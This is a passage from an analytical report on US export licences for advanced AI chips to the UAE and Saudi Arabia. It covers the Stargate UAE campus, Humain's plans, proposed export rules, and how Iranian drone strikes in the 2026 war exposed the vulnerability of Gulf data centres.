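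But Soliman did not expect the UAE to break with China. He told Reuters that the agreement let the UAE deepen its technology partnership with the United States "while still preserving trade ties with China", and that it would follow American standards where they mattered most, in computing, cloud services and chip supply. KSL reported that Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were still present in the UAE. Soliman thought the continuing trade made the bargain acceptable to Abu Dhabi, but it was part of the problem for a critic who feared that Chinese companies would find friends and employees inside the campus.

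Brett McGurk, formerly the National Security Council's Middle East coordinator, defended the bargain in August 2025, saying he did not know how the United States could win the AI race without partners that had "massive capital, ready access to energy" and were willing to reinvest "dollar for dollar" in American construction. By then he was advising Cisco, which stood to win a contract from Stargate UAE. His arguments about investment and energy are in tension, because the matching data centres in the United States would need electricity too. An American shortage would constrain them, although the UAE's money could help pay for new power plants. If there is enough electricity for them, there is less need to build in Abu Dhabi.

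The agreement's defenders had least to say to critics of the UAE's own government. OpenAI described its programme for countries as "rooted in democratic values", but the UAE has hereditary rulers and allows no political parties. Al Otaiba pointed to the country's record of protecting American weapons and running a civilian nuclear programme under strict safeguards. That record is relevant to whether the UAE would let technology leak to China, but it does not protect Emirati dissidents, because the state would be an authorised customer. The New York Times reported that G42 had promised in 2024 not to use Microsoft's technology for surveillance. The official statements of May 2025 mentioned "responsible AI" but did not repeat that promise.

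The objections slowed the deal. In October 2025, Maccioni reported that the campus agreement was still not final because of security concerns about the UAE's ties to China. The White House had announced in May that the two countries had signed an AI agreement, so the unresolved parts were probably the details that Freifeld's source said a working group would handle. G42 started building without waiting for the working group to finish.

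### What G42 has built

*Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) reported that builders had poured more than 100,000 cubic metres of concrete for the first 200 MW. G42 expected to complete the whole gigawatt in three years, according to UAE Preferred. Semafor reported that G42 had also begun looking for tenants for the other 4 GW and by October 2025 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and the chip designer AMD.

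The first 200 MW seems to have missed its date and had probably not opened by mid-November 2026. In September, The Straits Times still described it as due to start that year. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported on 26 October, nearly four weeks after the third quarter ended, that G42 had given no specific date. On 17 November, IT Business Net wrote that the capacity was "supposed to be live this year". The last two are weak sources that may repeat old announcements, but an opening would have been major news for G42, and neither mentions one.

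The UAE Embassy's June statement, *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026), gave a larger figure, saying the first 500 MW of the campus would open by the end of 2026. The extra 300 MW might belong to other tenants, since the embassy was describing the whole campus rather than Stargate UAE. But the embassy did not name those tenants, and G42's own target remained 200 MW. The embassy also said the UAE was well ahead of its first-year targets for investment in the United States, but did not give the targets or the capacity of any American data centre that counted towards them.

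Some chips have arrived. Al Otaiba confirmed in May 2026 that the UAE had received its first batch of advanced Nvidia chips, with more on the way, although he did not say how many or which building they were for. The partners have chosen GB300s for Stargate UAE, and The Times of Israel put the likely number in the first phase at 100,000. That estimate rests on the research firm TrendForce's figure of about 140 kW for a 72-chip system:

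100,000 ÷ 72 × 140 kW ≈ 194 MW

This counts only the computing equipment. If the 200 MW also has to cover cooling and other losses, it could power only about 59,000 to 68,000 GB300s, based on Epoch AI's multipliers. Even the lower number is well above the 35,000 that the Commerce Department authorised for G42 in November 2025 (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*). Filling the first phase would therefore require further approvals or chips that an American partner imported under its own licence.

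The Iran war has changed the plans for the rest of the campus. State-backed companies kept building during the war after taking steps to protect their workers, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). But people briefed on the plans told Reuters that the UAE would probably spread the capacity planned beyond Stargate UAE across several sites. G42 said work on the campus was progressing as planned.

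### The power supply

Commerce said that nuclear, solar and gas plants would power the campus. Masdar's new 1 GW solar and battery project, on which work began in October 2025, and a new 1 GW gas plant at Al Dhafra are meant to supply AI data centres in particular. The state-linked utilities TAQA and EWEC secured $980 million of financing for the gas plant in December 2025, according to MEES. The plant is open-cycle, so it wastes more heat than the most efficient gas plants, but it can start quickly, which makes it a good backup for Masdar's panels during a run of dusty days.

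Neither project will be ready for the first 200 MW. According to Enerdata, the gas plant should start by May 2027, and Masdar's project is also due in 2027. Until then, the cluster will have to draw on the existing grid, including the Barakah nuclear plant. This should be manageable, since running 200 MW of computing equipment all year, with cooling, would use about 2.1 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 1.2% of the UAE's electricity demand in 2025.

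Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the full campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the country currently does, while IT Business Net calculates 30%. The estimates differ in what they take "5 GW" to cover. If it is the power of the whole site, a year of constant use comes to 43.8 TWh, which is 25% of the 173 TWh the UAE used in 2025. If it is the computing equipment alone, cooling raises the total to 51.7 TWh, or about 30%.

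The consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecast in March 2026 that all data centres in the UAE would use just over 6 TWh in 2030. Stargate UAE alone would use about 10 TWh if it ran at full power all year. IT Business Net suggests that the forecasters counted the ordinary rented data-centre space that banks and telecoms companies use, and left out the AI campus. They may also have doubted that much of the campus would be running by 2030. The two plants due in 2027 could together supply the first gigawatt, but the other four gigawatts would need several more projects of the same size.

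## Licences for the UAE, Saudi Arabia and other hosts, from September 2025

After the May 2025 agreement, BIS still had to license each buyer before anyone could ship chips to the UAE, and it granted no such licences until September. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025) that the company had almost run out of computing capacity in the country by September.

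### Why the chips waited

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would not approve the licences until the UAE had finalised its investments in the United States, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report*. Some people involved privately blamed Lutnick for the delay, while other reports attributed it to the Emiratis' slowness in committing their money.

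A US official confirmed in October that the first licences came after the UAE had made concrete plans for reciprocal investment, according to NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a Bloomberg story. The UAE was to match the value of the chips it received dollar for dollar, and the timing of later licences would depend partly on how its investment plans developed.

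Investing as much in the United States as the chips cost is a much lighter obligation than building an equal data centre there, which is the kind of match the White House had announced in May. Reuters, in a report carried by KFGO, valued 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, at about $1 billion. At that price, the chips for a 1 GW data centre would cost roughly $8 billion to $11 billion, while Epoch AI estimates that building an equal data centre in the United States would cost about $38 billion. Even 500,000 chips a year, the reported ceiling, would require only about $14 billion of matching investment, a tenth of the yearly average that the UAE had already pledged.

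Security was the other obstacle. Before Trump's trip to the Gulf, the United States had at one point planned to approve about 100,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE. Some officials thought that it had received too little for raising this to 500,000, especially on China, and that the security conditions in the May agreement were not detailed enough. An investment condition does not address the security objection, because a fund can buy a share of a data centre in Texas without improving security at data centres in Abu Dhabi.

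The officials also disagreed about how much competition the United States faced. Huawei had offered Emirati customers a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips and remote access to better systems in China. David Sacks, the White House adviser, took offers like this as a reason to move faster. Others thought such a small offer showed how little Huawei could supply.

Rachel Ziemba, a risk analyst quoted in Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), suggested that "bandwidth issues" in the administration may also have contributed to the delay. She thought the Saudi deals were stalling even more.

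### The first licences went to American companies

Microsoft obtained its licences in September 2025 and disclosed them on 3 November. They allowed it to ship GB300s with computing power equal to 60,400 A100s, under what Microsoft called "updated and stringent technology safeguards". Microsoft did not publish the safeguards, so outsiders cannot compare them with the 2024 conditions.

Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) describes the shipment as more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, but the number of machines is far smaller. If a GB300 does about two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100, its TPP is about 39,600, and the licences cover roughly 7,600 chips:

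60,400 × 4,992 ÷ 39,600 ≈ 7,600

These would need 19 to 26 MW of site power but would nearly quadruple Microsoft's licensed computing power in the UAE, from 21,500 to 81,900 A100 equivalents.

The day before Microsoft's announcement, CBS broadcast an interview in which Trump said of Nvidia's most advanced chips that "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States". His Commerce Department had already licensed such chips for Abu Dhabi, but he was answering a question about China and may have been speaking loosely.

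Other American companies also received licences that autumn. Bloomberg's sources named only Oracle, and put the approved shipments at several billion dollars. If that means $3 billion, it would buy about 105,000 chips at Reuters' price, or about 55,000 with servers and networks included at Epoch AI's prices. Even 55,000 chips would fill most of the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, which Oracle is to operate with OpenAI. Microsoft's licences can account for only a small part of the total.

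BIS regulates all these companies at home, so the licences kept ownership and operation of the chips with firms that American officials could most easily pressure. Lutnick had told lawmakers in June that allies could buy AI chips if "an approved American data center operator" ran them and an approved American company operated the cloud. BIS did not include G42, which wanted to own its chips, in the licences.

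G42 had held some chip licences under Biden, and it argued that its security already exceeded their requirements. According to Semafor, the company screens customers and staff, does not let Chinese nationals work in its data centres, and keeps the computing network physically separate from cameras and cooling systems. It also watches for changes in computing load that might mean a customer is training a very large model. But G42 had little left to offer. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, and its executives travelled to Washington repeatedly in 2025 to press their case, while the company built up computing capacity in the United States and ties with other American chipmakers.

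### Approvals for G42 and Humain

BIS changed course on 19 November 2025, when the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approvals for G42 and for Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s. The statement is unclear about whether that limit applied to each company or to both combined. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, and Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) both reported a limit of 35,000 each, so the two approvals together covered up to 70,000.

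The word "equivalent" means that the limit applies to computing power, not the number of chips. A company could presumably have bought about 87,500 H100s, but it would get fewer than 35,000 chips if it waited for a more powerful generation.

Commerce made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said that BIS would monitor compliance, but it published no list of the requirements. It said that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some details were still open when it announced the approvals. In *U.S. AI Statecraft*, an October paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Chavez (2025) had expected Gulf licences to ban Chinese technology and personnel, require logging and audits, and give American inspectors a right of entry. These conditions would be sensible, but Commerce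 has not confirmed them.

Commerce also did not mention Lutnick's condition that an American company must run the chips. If BIS dropped it, the approvals were a larger concession than the 35,000 figure suggests, since a state-linked company in each country could now own the chips, operate them and choose the customers. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) favours more exports to the Gulf but calls for a clear roadmap that includes publishing the requirements. Other hosts could then build to meet them, and critics in Congress could check compliance.

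### What Saudi Arabia promised

The Humain approval came during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's first visit to the United States since 2018. Until then, Saudi Arabia had announced large purchases with very few publicly known security arrangements. Chavez found no US-Saudi government agreement like the one between the US and the UAE, and no company-level agreement like the one between Microsoft and G42.

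On 19 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. According to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’*, it draws on the kingdom's advantages in land and energy. The State Department, quoted in MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025), listed the supply of advanced semiconductors first among the partnership's subjects, ahead of AI applications, infrastructure, training and investment.

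The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) refers to an AI memorandum of understanding, which may be the same document. It describes the memorandum as giving the kingdom access to American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence", but doesn't name China or explain what the protection involves. Reuters later saw an American document stating that Saudi Arabia had to give government-to-government assurances before it could buy advanced chips, so the two governments probably had more in writing than either released.

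The crown prince also raised Saudi Arabia's investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) puts the total assets of the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the sovereign wealth fund that owns Humain, at $900 billion, which is less than the new pledge. By September 2026, the fund was telling its companies to rely less on state money, and Humain was seeking outside investors for its own data centres. The fund will therefore struggle to send hundreds of billions of dollars abroad.

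It is hard to say how much of the pledge was made in exchange for chips, because the same visit also produced a defence agreement, approval for future F-35 deliveries, a sale of nearly 300 tanks and a declaration on civil nuclear cooperation. The UAE's dollar-for-dollar match links a sum of money to a number of chips, but the White House announced no such formula for Saudi Arabia.

### Humain's plans

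Humain has announced plans to buy far more chips than it is known to have a licence for. When the company launched in May 2025, Nvidia said Humain would build up to 500 MW of data centres over five years, starting with a system of 18,000 GB300s. On the day of the November approval, HUMAIN (2025) raised the target to as many as 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years. That plan covers data centres in both Saudi Arabia and the United States, though reports often give the figure as Saudi alone. Humain did not say how it would divide the chips between the two countries, and those it installs in the United States need no export licence.

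Elon Musk's xAI, one of two American companies with large parts in the Saudi plan, agreed with Humain to develop a network of data centres around a main site of at least 500 MW. It would be xAI's first major deployment outside the United States. At 2.5 to 3.4 kW a chip, 500 MW could power between 150,000 and 200,000 chips. Humain said the computing power would help train future versions of Grok, xAI's model. The site could therefore bring frontier training to Saudi Arabia, although the Biden administration had tried to keep such training in the United States.

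Amazon Web Services (AWS) plans to deploy and manage up to 150,000 accelerators in an "AI Zone" in Riyadh. Humain described them all as Nvidia chips, but Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) includes Amazon's own Trainium AI chips in the total.

These projects differ a lot in who controls the chips. In the AI Zone, AWS will run the cloud and can close a customer's account, as Microsoft can in Abu Dhabi. In Humain's separate data centres with Nvidia, Chavez expected Humain to own and operate the whole system. No American company would then control the Saudi state's access to the chips, so BIS would have to rely on the licence and on its power to refuse the next one.

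Humain's more recent plans are much smaller. In October 2026, it announced about 27,000 more Nvidia chips with up to 84 MW of capacity. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) summarises the details, which first appeared in The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026):

| Phase | Chips | Power | User | Planned date |
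|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell B300 | About 6,000 | 14 MW | Not stated | From late 2026 |
| Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation | About 15,000 | 50 MW | An unnamed American customer | June 2027 |
| Vera Rubin | About 6,000 | 20 MW | Humain's own cloud | July or August 2027 |

The two Vera Rubin chip counts divide a reported total of 21,000 in proportion to each project's electrical power. Both projects still depended on final agreements. Humain did not say whether the 84 MW was included in its earlier targets. If it is additional, the 27,000 chips and the 18,000 GB300s planned in 2025 total 45,000, more than the November approval allows even before counting the newer chips' greater computing power. Humain would then need another licence, unless the American customer obtained one for its share.

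Humain also arranged up to $667 million of loans from the kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund in November 2026, as Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million is for chips that will use about 25 MW, and up to $373 million is for substations, power lines and grid connections for as much as 1 GW. At Reuters' price, the chip loan would buy about 10,000 GB300s, which is consistent with the 25 MW figure.

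Nexithon Technologies sees the loans as a bet that grid connections will become scarcer than chips. They also suit Humain while its next licence is uncertain, because substations take years to build and need no permission from Washington. If the chips arrive late, Humain will have spent a few hundred million dollars too early, but a late grid connection could leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle.

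### Saudi Arabia's legal status

The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in the same legal position when BIS approved the November sales, but that changed in July 2026, when BIS moved the UAE to Country Group A:5 and let G42 buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027. Saudi Arabia is not in A:5, so Humain still needs a licence for the same purchases.

Mohammed Soliman told Hancock that Humain was bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for "a G42-style arrangement with Washington". G42 has held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. But Humain also has financial reasons to look for investors. It wants 1.9 GW of computing capacity by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, and the state is reluctant to pay for all of it. The company is planning a $2.5 billion data-centre fund and hopes to list its shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029.

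Needing a licence also leaves Humain more exposed to shifts in political opinion in Washington. Hancock reports that in November 2026, Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, urged Congress to pass a group of bills on chip controls, and John Moolenaar wanted such controls in the annual defence bill.

### Announced chips and licensed chips

The known licences cover only a small part of what governments and companies have announced.

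| Buyer | Announced or reported | Known licences, September to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| American companies in the UAE | Up to 400,000 chips a year | Microsoft: about 7,600 GB300s. Oracle and others: perhaps 50,000 to 100,000 chips |
| G42 | Up to 100,000 chips a year | Up to 35,000 GB300s |
| Humain | Up to 600,000 chips in three years, some of them in the United States | Up to 35,000 GB300s |

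At 2 to 3 kW each, 35,000 chips need 70 to 105 MW, or 119 MW at the highest estimate for a hot climate. The chips approved for G42 would therefore use about 2% of the campus's 5 GW capacity, and those approved for Humain would make up about 6% of its 600,000 chips.

Construction was probably at least as tight a limit as licensing, so the gap does not mean that BIS refused the rest. A buyer has little reason to order chips years before it has a building for them, and the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi had probably not opened a year after the approvals. Saudi Arabia had 467 MW of total data-centre capacity in early 2026. Humain's 600,000 chips would need 1.5 to 2 GW if all were installed there, or three to four times as much.

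But licensing in small batches did preserve American leverage. After each batch, BIS could look at the buyer's reports before approving more.

### Which other hosts have to bargain

A host needs a bargain only if its buyers need licences. Besides the UAE and Saudi Arabia, the 2023 rule covered energy-rich Kazakhstan, Kuwait and Qatar, whose governments would also have to negotiate. Norway has plentiful hydroelectricity but is not subject to a general licence requirement, so its government did not have to match the investment or promise to change its security laws when OpenAI announced a data centre at Narvik in July 2025. The plans were for 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, almost three times as many as BIS approved for G42.

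Malaysian buyers did not need licences under the 2023 rule, but American officials worried that chips were passing through the country to China. In July 2025, the Malaysian government introduced its own permit requirement for exports and transshipments of American AI chips. Unlike an investment pledge, this addressed diversion directly, but it did not cover remote access. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce announced licence requirements for five more countries, including Malaysia, in November 2026.

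| Host | What it gave or promised | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Investment matching its chips, a $1.4 trillion pledge, closer security rules | Licences from September 2025, then A:5 status |
| Saudi Arabia | A pledge of almost $1 trillion, government assurances | Approval for up to 35,000 GB300s, but no A:5 status |
| Malaysia | Its own permits for moving American chips | No licence requirement until November 2026 |
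| Norway | No export bargain | No general licence requirement |

The UAE and Saudi Arabia made the largest promises because they started with the least access. Norway got better terms because it is a close ally, a status the Gulf states could not quickly buy. Malaysia's experience might discourage other hosts from acting before they have an agreement, although Malaysia's permits may not have worked well enough to satisfy BIS.

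### The American AI Exports Program

The export programme that Trump ordered in July 2025 starts with American companies rather than host countries. The companies form consortia to offer complete AI packages, and the Commerce Department chooses which to support. Commerce later renamed the programme the American SI Exports Program, using the administration's term "Super Intelligence" for AI. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes a new office intended as the main national gateway for these exports.

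Commerce had received 78 applications to the US AI export program by mid-July 2026, three times as many as it expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials warned that they did not have enough staff for their growing commercial work. Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reports that in November Commerce selected 33 consortia, including one with the software company Salesforce, and promised them priority in export reviews.

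Priority review would have been valuable to Microsoft in the summer of 2025, when it was running out of capacity. But a faster review does not guarantee approval, and if Commerce is short of staff, reviewing 33 consortia first will delay other applicants.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, worried that the programme would approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. They wanted the administration to use it for economic statecraft. On that view, helping Salesforce sell to a country that already buys American software would achieve little, but a package for a government seriously considering Huawei might merit some public support.

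### The proposal to tie exports to investment

In early 2026, officials considered turning the Gulf approach into a rule for the whole world. Alper and Nellis described a draft in March, based on a document that Reuters had seen. It set heavier requirements for larger installations:

| Size of installation | What the draft could require |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | A licence, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that stopped them from being linked into a cluster |
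| Up to 100,000 chips | Assurances from the host government to the United States |
| Up to 200,000 chips | Visits by American export-control officials as well |
| 200,000 chips or more | Investment in American AI data centres, or security guarantees |

The approvals for G42 and Humain would have fallen in the second row. The 500 MW xAI site would have fallen in the third, since it could hold 150,000 to 200,000 chips, and the 1 GW Stargate UAE would have been well into the last. For that last row, Alper and Nellis wrote that the government was considering investment or security guarantees, whereas according to RANE's *U.S. White House Weighs Regulations Restricting AI Chip Shipments Abroad* (2026), a host would have to make robust security promises and also pledge "matching" investments. Under the first version, a rich host might have avoided the security requirement by investing.

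Commerce confirmed that it was discussing new rules and said they would formalise the approach of its Middle East agreements, but denied that they would resemble Biden's Diffusion Rule. They would have gone further than Biden's rule in one respect, by making a Norwegian or Japanese buyer of 200,000 chips meet the same demands as an Emirati one. Biden had exempted close allies from most restrictions.

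Saif Khan, a former Biden official at the Institute for Progress, thought the rule could help stop diversion to China and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But he said its worldwide reach raised concerns that the administration meant to use it "as negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security". The two purposes can conflict, because a large enough investment gives officials a reason to approve a host's chips before they are satisfied with its security, and a host with excellent security but little capital has no way to qualify.

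There is still a case for asking host countries for matching investment. A large campus abroad uses chips that could have gone to an American one, and the investment would replace some of that capacity at home, but only if it was new.

Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026, eight days after Reuters reported it. An official described the discussions as preliminary, according to Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The withdrawal spared allies such as Norway the new demands but did not cancel the UAE's dollar-for-dollar commitment. It also left other Gulf hosts without a published figure for how much investment or security Washington would want for a given number of chips.

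## The 2026 Iran war and the safety of Gulf data centres

Iranian drones had damaged three American-owned data centres in the Gulf by the time Commerce withdrew its draft rule on 13 March 2026. The United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran on 28 February and had killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated mainly against the Gulf states, several of which host American forces. American negotiators had spent three years on the risk that China would obtain Gulf chips or use them remotely, but the publicly known terms of the bargains did not deal with the risk of another country bombing the data centres.

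### What Iran hit

On the afternoon of 1 March, "objects" struck an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre in the UAE and started a fire, AWS said. 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* quotes the company's first notice, which said firefighters cut off the power supply and the generators while they put out the fire. AWS confirmed the next day that drones had directly hit two of its UAE sites and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain. It warned that the physical damage would make recovery slow, Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported. The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* cites Reuters as saying the UAE strike was the first known time military action had disrupted a major American technology company's data centre.

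AWS divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power supplies. A customer that keeps copies in two zones can survive the loss of one if failures are independent. If each zone had a 1% chance of failing in a given week, both would fail in the same week only about once in 10,000 weeks. But an attacker can make failures coincide. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the usual backup arrangements failed because Iran hit two of the three UAE zones at almost the same time.

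The database company MongoDB, whose customers rent AWS servers, kept a dated log of the outage. The table combines this log, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), with AWS's September statement, which Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

| Date in 2026 | UAE region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Two zones impaired; AWS expects recovery to take at least a day | One zone impaired; same estimate |
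| 26 March | Two zones still impaired | MongoDB's customers cannot change their databases |
| 1 April | No improvement | Databases down, with no way to move or restore them |
| 30 April | AWS expects recovery to take several months | Same estimate |
| 15 September | AWS gives up on data held only in one of the zones | Effectively offline |

The situation in Bahrain worsened in late March, when drone activity disrupted the region again. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reported another strike in early April, and Amazon declined to comment on it.

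The public noticed a much shorter outage. Banking, payment and ride-hailing services across the Gulf had trouble for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). AWS said most of its customers had since restarted in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. A bank can do this because its systems need few servers, but the users of a 1 GW AI campus would have to find hundreds of thousands of spare accelerators elsewhere.

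Other reported attacks are less certain. Ynet's *Iran targets OpenAI’s $30B UAE data center, threatens ‘total destruction’ in warning* says Iran "reportedly" caused significant damage to Oracle facilities in Dubai. On 21 July, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) said it had destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation. Amazon's Bahrain cloud region had already been offline for months, so the outage was not evidence for or against the claim.

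The IRGC made that claim after a ceasefire failed. The United States and Iran had agreed to stop fighting on 17 June, but the truce collapsed after Iran allegedly attacked three ships in the Strait of Hormuz on 7 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*.

### Threats against the Abu Dhabi campus

Iran also threatened the Abu Dhabi campus by name. At the end of March, the IRGC listed 18 companies whose facilities it would treat as military targets, and accused American technology and AI firms of helping to plan assassinations in Iran. The list in bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* includes G42, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, four of the six partners in Stargate UAE. The IRGC told the companies' employees to leave their workplaces and told residents within a kilometre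 to evacuate.

On 3 April, an IRGC general, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, released a video with aerial footage of the Stargate UAE site. He threatened to strike it if President Trump carried out his own threat to bomb Iranian power plants and desalination facilities. The Next Web (2026) describes this as the first Iranian threat to the facility by name. Zolfaghari was therefore trying to deter an American attack by threatening the campus, which makes sense only if he thought Washington would care about losing it.

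Iran's armed forces also published a map of the site's supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the complex is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran targeted during the war. As of September, no one had reported a strike on the campus.

### Why a campus is hard to protect

A campus of 10 square miles is fixed in place and visible in satellite images. Epoch AI uses such images to find cooling units, and anyone planning an attack can do the same. The campus's size offers some protection, because a drone that lands at random will probably hit sand. But a few substations and cooling plants serve many buildings, and even undamaged chips cannot run without them. Firefighters in the UAE shut down an AWS data centre by cutting its power.

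The sales lost during a long stoppage can rival the cost of the equipment. At Epoch AI's prices, 200 MW of computing equipment and its buildings cost about $7.6 billion. If SemiAnalysis is right that a gigawatt can earn up to $100 billion a year, leaving 200 MW idle for six months would lose as much as $10 billion in sales. At a tenth of that revenue, the loss would still be $1 billion. AWS was still replacing damaged infrastructure after six months. A campus that lost large transformers or turbines would also have to compete for new ones with American buyers, who have already filled the manufacturers' order books.

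Air defence helps, but it has to work nearly every time. Suppose that Iran sends 40 drones and the defenders shoot down each one with a probability of 95%. On average two get through, and the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

Iran can repeat such attacks because drones are relatively cheap. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* describes how drones let an attacker keep up the pressure while saving its better missiles for selected targets.

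The supply routes are exposed too. Ships bound for Abu Dhabi's own ports must pass through the Strait of Hormuz. A photograph in Kahn (2026), *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, shows smoke rising from Dubai's port at Jebel Ali after a reported Iranian strike on the first day of the attacks. Chips are light and valuable enough to fly in, so a closed strait would probably delay transformers and cooling plants more than chips. A closed airport would delay both. Undersea cables also run through the strait, and the campus would need working cables to sell AI services to customers 2,000 miles away.

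### What the licence conditions leave out

The licence conditions address theft, espionage and diversion, but do nothing to protect a data centre from drones. Even the detailed security rules that BIS wrote for the abandoned Diffusion Rule, which included guard patrols and windowless server rooms, were designed to stop intruders on foot or online.

If Iran destroyed 10,000 accelerators in Abu Dhabi, the United States and its partners would lose computing power they were counting on, but no rival would gain any, as one would if a Chinese company secretly rented the chips. In terms of the four questions about control, Iran showed at the AWS sites that a hostile state can stop the use of chips it does not own, operate or rent.

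An attack could also make theft easier. If workers evacuate a burning data centre, guards may be absent for days, and an inspector may be unable to tell which of several thousand servers burned and which were stolen. BIS could impose a requirement for this situation, for example a count of surviving chips within a set number of days, but neither BIS nor the companies have announced such a requirement.

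### What the companies and the UAE did

Most of the builders carried on. G42 kept working on the campus but told Reuters that the details were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. OpenAI reported good progress. AWS told customers in both countries to move their work elsewhere but said it remained committed to them.

The war's effect on OpenAI's commitment is harder to judge. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had not signed a lease more than a year after the announcement. OpenAI had been expected to take a fifth of the 5 GW, equal to all of Stargate UAE. The war may have made it hesitate, but it had not signed a lease in the nine months before the war either, and the partners had other reasons for delay, including the slow chip licences.

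The UAE responded to the attacks by redesigning the campus. The Straits Times reported that officials planned to add electronic jamming and interceptors against drones and missiles. They were also likely to use blast-resistant concrete and install extra backup power and cooling. Some of these changes would be made to the first phase at its existing site. The rest of the campus was planned for dispersed sites, some of which might be underground. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that planners were considering similar protection for Dubai's new main airport. Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a final plan or what the plan would cost.

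If the UAE splits the remaining 4 GW into four sites, each will still be about as large as the biggest American data centres of 2026, and as tempting a target. Twenty sites of 200 MW would be safer. They could run models for users well, but training one frontier model across them would be harder because the chips would have to exchange huge amounts of data over long distances. Each site would also need its own guards and administrators, and American officials would have to visit all twenty to check that they meet the licence conditions.

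Building underground protects the servers better than the equipment around them, because heat still has to escape to the surface and power still has to come in. Officials were considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, including data the military uses. If Emirati forces share the network, Iran will find it easier to justify attacking it, and American officials will have to decide whether the terms on which they supplied the chips allow military use.

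Insurance may become a significant cost. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so an owner has to buy separate cover or bear the risk itself. If the buildings and equipment of a one-gigawatt data centre were worth $38 billion, a premium of 1% a year would be $380 million. Cutting the price of electricity from 10 cents per kWh to 5 would save the same data centre about $530 million a year, assuming cooling and other losses added 20% to its power use. A premium of 1.4% would cancel that saving. The Gulf's remaining attraction would then be speed, which a redesign would reduce.

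### Whether the war weakened the case for Gulf campuses

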